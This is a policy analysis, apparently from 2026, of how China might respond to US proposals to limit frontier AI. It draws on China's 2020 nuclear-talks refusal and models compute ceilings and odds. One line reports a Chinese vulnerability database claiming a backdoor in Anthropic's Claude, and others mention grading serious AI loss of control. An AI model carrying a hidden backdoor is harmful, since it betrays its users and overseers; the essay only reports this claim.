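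Standing beside Trump at the White House, Xi described China's position differently, speaking of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". But Trump may have described Beijing's position on slowing down accurately. Neither government wanted to slow down, and each gave the other as a reason. Bessent said that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", but there is no public sign that he had asked them. Chinese experts said that American companies wanted a slowdown only to hold China back, which let the experts avoid saying what kind of slowdown China could accept.

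None of the American government's known proposals to China would have stopped either country from building, training or releasing a model. The Biden administration considered managing AI jointly with China in 2022, but it chose chip controls without putting the idea to Beijing. Its 2024 agreement with China was about who decides to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration has proposed incident alerts and exchanges about testing. Officials may have suggested something stronger in private, and "joint guardrails" could yet become a limit, but no formal offer of a reciprocal limit on frontier AI is public.

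The nuclear proposal was also vague, since the United States never said how many warheads China could keep. But in 2020 the American president wanted China to accept a limit, and a special envoy spent months demanding one. On AI, the president opposed limits, and the people asking for them could not bind their own government. A Chinese official who said yes to Amodei would have received nothing from Washington in return. China's response to the September calls is therefore weak evidence of how it would answer an American president who offered to restrain American companies.

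### The language of 2020 and 2026

Chinese officials and state media have nevertheless made arguments about AI that resemble those they made about the nuclear talks. The table compares their statements on the two subjects.

| Argument | Nuclear talks, 2020 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal is a ploy | "Political tricks" (Zhao Lijian, Foreign Ministry) | A "Cold War playbook" (Global Times) |
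| America wants to stay on top | It seeks "a free hand" to pursue superiority (Fu Cong, Foreign Ministry) | It seeks "technological hegemony" (Commerce Ministry) |
| The leader must act first | The largest arsenals bring "special and primary responsibilities" (Hua Chunying, Foreign Ministry) | Washington must prove that the rules bind its own companies (CCTV's account) |
| Other forums are better | The Conference on Disarmament and the five-power forum (Hua) | The United Nations (Mao Ning, Foreign Ministry) |
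| China is too far behind | "Not on the same order of magnitude" (Hua) | Absent from the Foreign Ministry's replies |

China's responses on AI resemble its responses on nuclear arms control closely enough to suggest a habit. When Americans propose restraint, Chinese speakers question the motive, say the country that is ahead should go first, and recommend a larger forum. An American negotiator can expect all three responses to almost any AI proposal, including one that China later accepts. For example, CCTV published its conditions less than four weeks before China agreed to the incident channel.

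But in 2020 the harshest words about trilateral nuclear talks came from Foreign Ministry officials, who also said plainly that China would not take part. In 2026 the ministry was evasive about AI, and most of the talk of containment came from state media and the experts they quoted, though the Commerce Ministry was the main exception. Because state media can attack a proposal without committing the government to reject it, Beijing has kept more room to change its answer on AI than it had on arms control after Geng Shuang told the United Nations that China would "never" join trilateral talks.

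China's main reason for refusing nuclear talks was that it had far fewer warheads. By some measures it is further behind in AI computing power than it was in warheads, yet neither Guo nor Mao asked for special treatment on those grounds. Qi claimed almost the opposite in Global Times, citing a Stanford index that put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 percent. By this account, Americans want a slowdown because China has nearly caught up. Ma told the newspaper that a leader whose advantage is becoming harder to keep will "want everyone else to slow down".

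Pride may explain why China did not argue that it was far behind in AI. The export controls may also explain it, since making that argument would have meant admitting that the controls worked. China's representatives still deflected a limit on AI without claiming to be far behind, which had been their main argument against nuclear talks in 2020. That makes it a little more likely that the size of China's nuclear arsenal was a convenient reason for refusing those talks and not the only one.

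The worry about lock-in has persisted even without the claim that China is weak. Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Chen that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". Jin Liang objected to the military declaration on similar grounds. A country can fear being held in second place whether it is eight months or eight years behind, and the fear may be stronger if it expects to overtake the leader soon.

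### China's warnings and rules at home

Beijing still appears to take the risks of AI seriously. One of the four main parts of Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July was about safety. According to Xiao, Xi asked countries to pass laws and set up monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, published his article on the dangers of AI on the same weekend as Amodei's essay. Rao counts six principal risks in Chen's article. Guo criticised the slowdown within days, and Beijing apparently saw no contradiction between that criticism and its own warnings about AI.

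Executives in China have also begun to discuss artificial general intelligence and the need to evaluate models for safety. Xiao mentions two who have done so publicly, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie, a co-founder of the developer Z.ai. She also describes Chinese suspicion of American models, similar to Washington's suspicion of Chinese ones. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Some of what China calls AI safety is protection against American AI, and a joint slowdown would do little to provide that protection.

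China also regulated its own AI companies earlier than the United States did. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require security assessments and algorithm registration for public services that could influence opinion. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Censorship is a large part of the purpose, as the 2023 measures require content to reflect "core socialist values". But the measures also give regulators power over what companies may offer to the public, which the US federal government has largely lacked. The 2023 measures do not apply to models that companies develop without offering them to the Chinese public, so they do not limit what companies can train.

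## What the record predicts for six kinds of AI offer

Americans have proposed, or could propose, at least six kinds of AI agreement to China. People disagree about why China refused nuclear talks, but they should all expect it to accept the three mildest offers and reject a freeze, whether they think it distrusts all limits, objected to the terms in 2020, or sees AI as a different matter. They should disagree about whether China would accept a hold on dangerous releases or an equal ceiling on computing power, neither of which the US government has formally proposed.

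| Offer | If China distrusts all limits | If China objected to the terms | If AI is a different case | Answer by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Accepts, reports little | Accepts | Accepts and uses it | Accepted |
| Exchange of pre-release testing methods | Accepts, hoping to gain technology | Accepts if both sides share | Accepts | Dialogue agreed, no exchange announced |
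| Joint safeguards against non-state actors | Accepts the aim, resists rules on open models | Accepts if the rules bind both | Accepts | US announced a protocol in May, no text published |
| Release hold above a jointly defined danger threshold | Refuses, or signs and evades | Considers it if American companies comply first | Accepts for a few dangers | None |
| Equal compute ceiling above China's present level | Refuses, or signs and later evades | Accepts if it can get the chips | Doubtful, because of growth and inspections | None |
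| Verified freeze at present levels | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses, unless an accident frightens it | Neither accepted nor refused |

### Offers that leave both countries free to build

China agreed to the incident channel in September 2026. Every reading can explain this, because China gave up no computing power and could hope to learn about American accidents. The readings differ more on how China would use the channel. If it only wanted to look cooperative, it should prefer vague rules that let it decide what to report.

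But an article from Yuyuan Tantian, the account that published China's conditions in August, called for firmer rules on risk reduction, which one would not expect if China wanted the channel only for show. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue") suggested that the two countries agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what information to share, with consequences for a country that failed to report. Washington has not publicly described anything so strict. The article cites people involved in the Chinese negotiations only for the plan to take up specific problems in November, so the proposals may be the account's own, though it often signals official thinking.

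An exchange of testing methods would also leave both countries free to build. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects one, though the dialogue carries no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Chinese academics have asked for much the same thing. An article from Tsinghua University's security studies centre, CISS, supports joint discussions of evaluation and safety testing. A scholar quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a sweeping US-China framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow steps, including joint exercises to rehearse for an AI emergency. She worries that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other.

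McGuire would expect China to accept the exchange because it wants American technology. On the other two readings, it would accept because the terms are equal or the danger is shared. China's requests might help distinguish these motives. Questions about how to detect a dangerous model would fit a concern for safety, while repeated requests for access to American models or chips would fit McGuire's account.

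Joint safeguards against terrorists and criminals have a longer history than the incident channel. In May 2026 Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep such groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He added that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. That fits McGuire's belief that a lead gives Washington leverage, but China also had its own reasons to cooperate on this subject. The sentences on AI that both governments issued in September, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), cover the dialogue and the incident channel but do not mention the protocol.

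The difficulty would come in turning best practices into rules, because nobody can control who uses open weights that people have already downloaded. If China distrusts all limits, it should endorse the aim and refuse any rule that affects its open models. If it objects only to unfair terms, it should want the rules to cover American companies' private models as well. According to the Center for American Progress (CAP), some experts took Xi's July speech as a hint that China might restrict its own open models if they caused security problems. Their reading would suggest AI gives China reasons for restraint that nuclear weapons did not.

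### A hold on dangerous releases

Of the six offers, a hold on releasing models above an agreed danger threshold is the mildest that would limit anyone. China has come closer to this idea than its attacks on American companies suggest. CAP mentions a Chinese proposal that China and the United States jointly test, and perhaps regulate, what is truly dangerous in AI models. Yuyuan Tantian's first suggestion for November was that the two countries grade AI risks together and decide which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control, which they would have to do to set a common threshold. China also has something to gain from a hold on American models such as Mythos, which its officials privately fear and cannot access, according to *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026).

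But China already gets part of this benefit without an agreement. Washington took Mythos off the market for weeks and had OpenAI control its release of GPT-5.6, while the US review system exempts Chinese open-weight models. CAP concludes that American models face far more restrictions in the United States than Chinese ones do. China had a similar advantage under New START. If Beijing mainly wants to keep such advantages, it will probably refuse a mutual hold. If it mainly wants the leading country to accept limits first, Washington can now argue that it has done so, but Beijing couldn't check this unless Washington published its secret rules.

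The two governments could also start with a duty to test models before release and decide later what happens if a model fails. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next", 2026) that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. A duty to test would be easier for China to accept than a hold, because a company could run the tests, get a bad result and release the model anyway. China's acceptance would therefore be weaker evidence of its attitude to limits.

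### A freeze and an equal ceiling in numbers

Suppose the United States has 100 units of AI computing power and China has 10, roughly the ratio Parrack estimated for their total capacity. The table compares a freeze with an equal ceiling of 120 units.

| | United States now | China now | US maximum | Chinese maximum | US units for each Chinese one at the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
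| Equal ceiling of 120 | 100 | 10 | 120 | 120 | 1 |

The freeze would keep China's computing power at a tenth of the American level for as long as it lasted. Under the ceiling, China could increase its computing power twelvefold, while the United States could increase its own by only a fifth.

The ceiling would not stop anyone on the day it took effect. If American computing power grew by 10 percent a year, the United States would take almost two years to reach the ceiling of 120. If both countries doubled their computing power every year, which is closer to the current pace, the United States would reach the ceiling in about three months and China in a little over three and a half years.

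American companies would probably want room for more than three months of growth, and China would have little reason to object to a higher ceiling. At the same rate of growth, a ceiling of 1,000 units would give the United States more than three years and China more than six and a half. The easiest ceiling to negotiate may therefore be one that wouldn't restrain either country soon. More efficient methods would weaken the ceiling further. If developers halved the computing power needed for a given model each year, 120 units could do in a year's time what 240 do now.

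China might also be unable to use its full allowance. Suppose, in line with McGuire's estimate of production in 2026, that American companies make 100 new units in a year and China makes 2. Even if China then doubled its production every year and never retired a chip, its total would not pass 120 units until the sixth year. With export controls in place, an equal ceiling could therefore leave China with much less than the United States for years.

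Beijing would therefore probably ask for American chips as part of the deal. Washington rejected that kind of trade in 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). This makes it hard to test whether China objects only to bad terms, because the terms most likely to satisfy China may be ones that few in Washington would offer.

Someone who thinks China opposes every limit would expect it to refuse the ceiling too. McGuire's own argument supports that prediction less firmly, because the ceiling would let China close the gap. Dodge and Hochberg would expect China to sign and then cheat, but a country with 10 units would need years to exceed a ceiling of 120. China's early compliance would therefore be almost no evidence of its honesty, and the United States would be the first to face any temptation to cheat.

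If AI differs from the nuclear case, inspections may deter China more than the ceiling would. The ceiling would not start to limit growth for years, but inspectors might arrive in the first year. China would be more likely to accept if the two countries could monitor compliance without on-site inspections.

On all three readings, China would refuse the freeze unless an accident first changed its leaders' priorities. Dodge and Hochberg think China might sign a pause it could secretly break, but effective verification would remove that appeal. In September Sam Altman suggested that a deal on AI safety could win Trump and Xi the Nobel Peace Prize, but neither leader wanted a slowdown, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

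Chinese analysts understand that a pause could bind American companies too. An article from Fudan University on an Anthropic report explains that the proposed pause would be conditional, simultaneous and verified, and would need both countries to take part. It then discusses how Anthropic has built a "safety narrative" as part of its long-term positioning. Making a pause reciprocal would therefore not remove the suspicion that it served an American company's interests.

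### How little the refusal of 2020 proves

A refusal that every explanation predicts is poor evidence for any of them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies the initial odds between two explanations by how many times more likely the event was under one than under the other. If a refusal was about equally likely under both, the odds barely change.

Take two simple explanations of China's behaviour, that it refuses all limits and that it refuses only bad terms, and start by treating them as equally likely. Suppose China was 95 percent likely to refuse in 2020 if it refuses all limits, and 90 percent likely if it refuses only bad terms. These numbers, like the others in this example, are illustrative guesses. The second is high because Washington offered China so little. The odds that China refuses all limits become:

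1 × (0.95 ÷ 0.90) = 1.06

That is a probability of about 51 percent, so the best-known episode in the debate has moved the belief by one percentage point.

The test ban of 1996 makes a much bigger difference. Suppose China was 10 percent likely to sign it if it refuses all limits, and 40 percent likely if it refuses only bad terms. The new odds are:

1.06 × (0.10 ÷ 0.40) = 0.26

The probability that China refuses all limits falls to about 21 percent. China's signing of the test ban is the stronger evidence because it was four times as likely under one explanation as under the other.

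A sceptic could reasonably make different guesses. China had nearly finished testing by 1996, so even a government that disliked limits might have signed the test ban treaty. A government that cared about the terms might also have gone to Vienna in 2020 to find out what they were. The table shows the effect of changing one guess at a time.

| | After the 2020 refusal | After the test ban as well |
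|---|---|---|
| Original guesses | 51% | 21% |
| Signing was 30% likely, not 10%, if China refuses all limits | 51% | 44% |
| Refusal was 50% likely, not 90%, if China refuses only bad terms | 66% | 32% |

The result depends heavily on the reason assumed for China signing the test ban, and much less on how strongly its officials worded their refusal in 2020. In none of the three versions is China more likely than not to refuse all limits. But the example covers only two explanations and leaves out secret cheating. It also relies on the government that signed in 1996 being a good guide to Xi's.

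The 21 percent estimate is based on China's record on nuclear weapons, and its attitude may not carry over to AI. If there is an even chance that it does, and otherwise the nuclear record is useless and the odds are fifty-fifty, the estimate rises to about 35 percent. If AI is a different case, Americans should be less reassured by the test ban and less worried by the 2020 refusal.

China's agreement to the incident channel barely changes the odds either, because both explanations made it likely.

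### Observations that would separate the readings

Some possible events would be much more likely under one reading than another.

- **A specific Chinese counter-offer.** If Beijing put a number or a danger threshold in writing and said what it would give up in return, it would be hard to maintain that it opposes all limits. Yuyuan Tantian's reporting rules are specific but would not limit anyone's AI. Trump's story about cutting 2,000 warheads does involve a limit, but China has not confirmed it.
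- **A refusal of terms that met China's own conditions.** Washington could agree with Beijing on what counts as a genuine security threat, and submit American companies to outside audits. If China then refused a hold on releases above that threshold, its objection could hardly have been to the terms. Washington would need to get the conditions in writing first, since China's conditions for joining nuclear reductions changed several times.
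- **Acceptance of inspection.** If China let foreigners check its data centres or test its unreleased models, and they found that it was keeping a meaningful limit, it would count against both McGuire and Dodge and Hochberg. A refusal would reveal less, because the weaker side has good reasons to keep inspectors out even if it intends to comply.
- **Enthusiasm that disappears when the checks improve.** If China quickly accepted a limit that relied on each government's word, then withdrew when Washington added reliable monitoring, Dodge and Hochberg's suspicion of cheating would look much stronger. Monitoring from outside would make the better test, because China could not so easily blame its withdrawal on spying.
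- **Restraint without a deal.** If China stopped its own companies from releasing dangerous open models while the United States promised nothing in return, it would show that AI gives Beijing reasons for restraint that have little to do with the balance of power.
- **AI talks that survive a quarrel.** China ended nuclear talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. In November 2026 Washington tightened chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen summit, but the two leaders still agreed on what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) called "minimum guardrails". If a large arms sale to Taiwan ended the new nuclear dialogue and left the AI dialogue running, that would be good evidence that China treats the two subjects differently.
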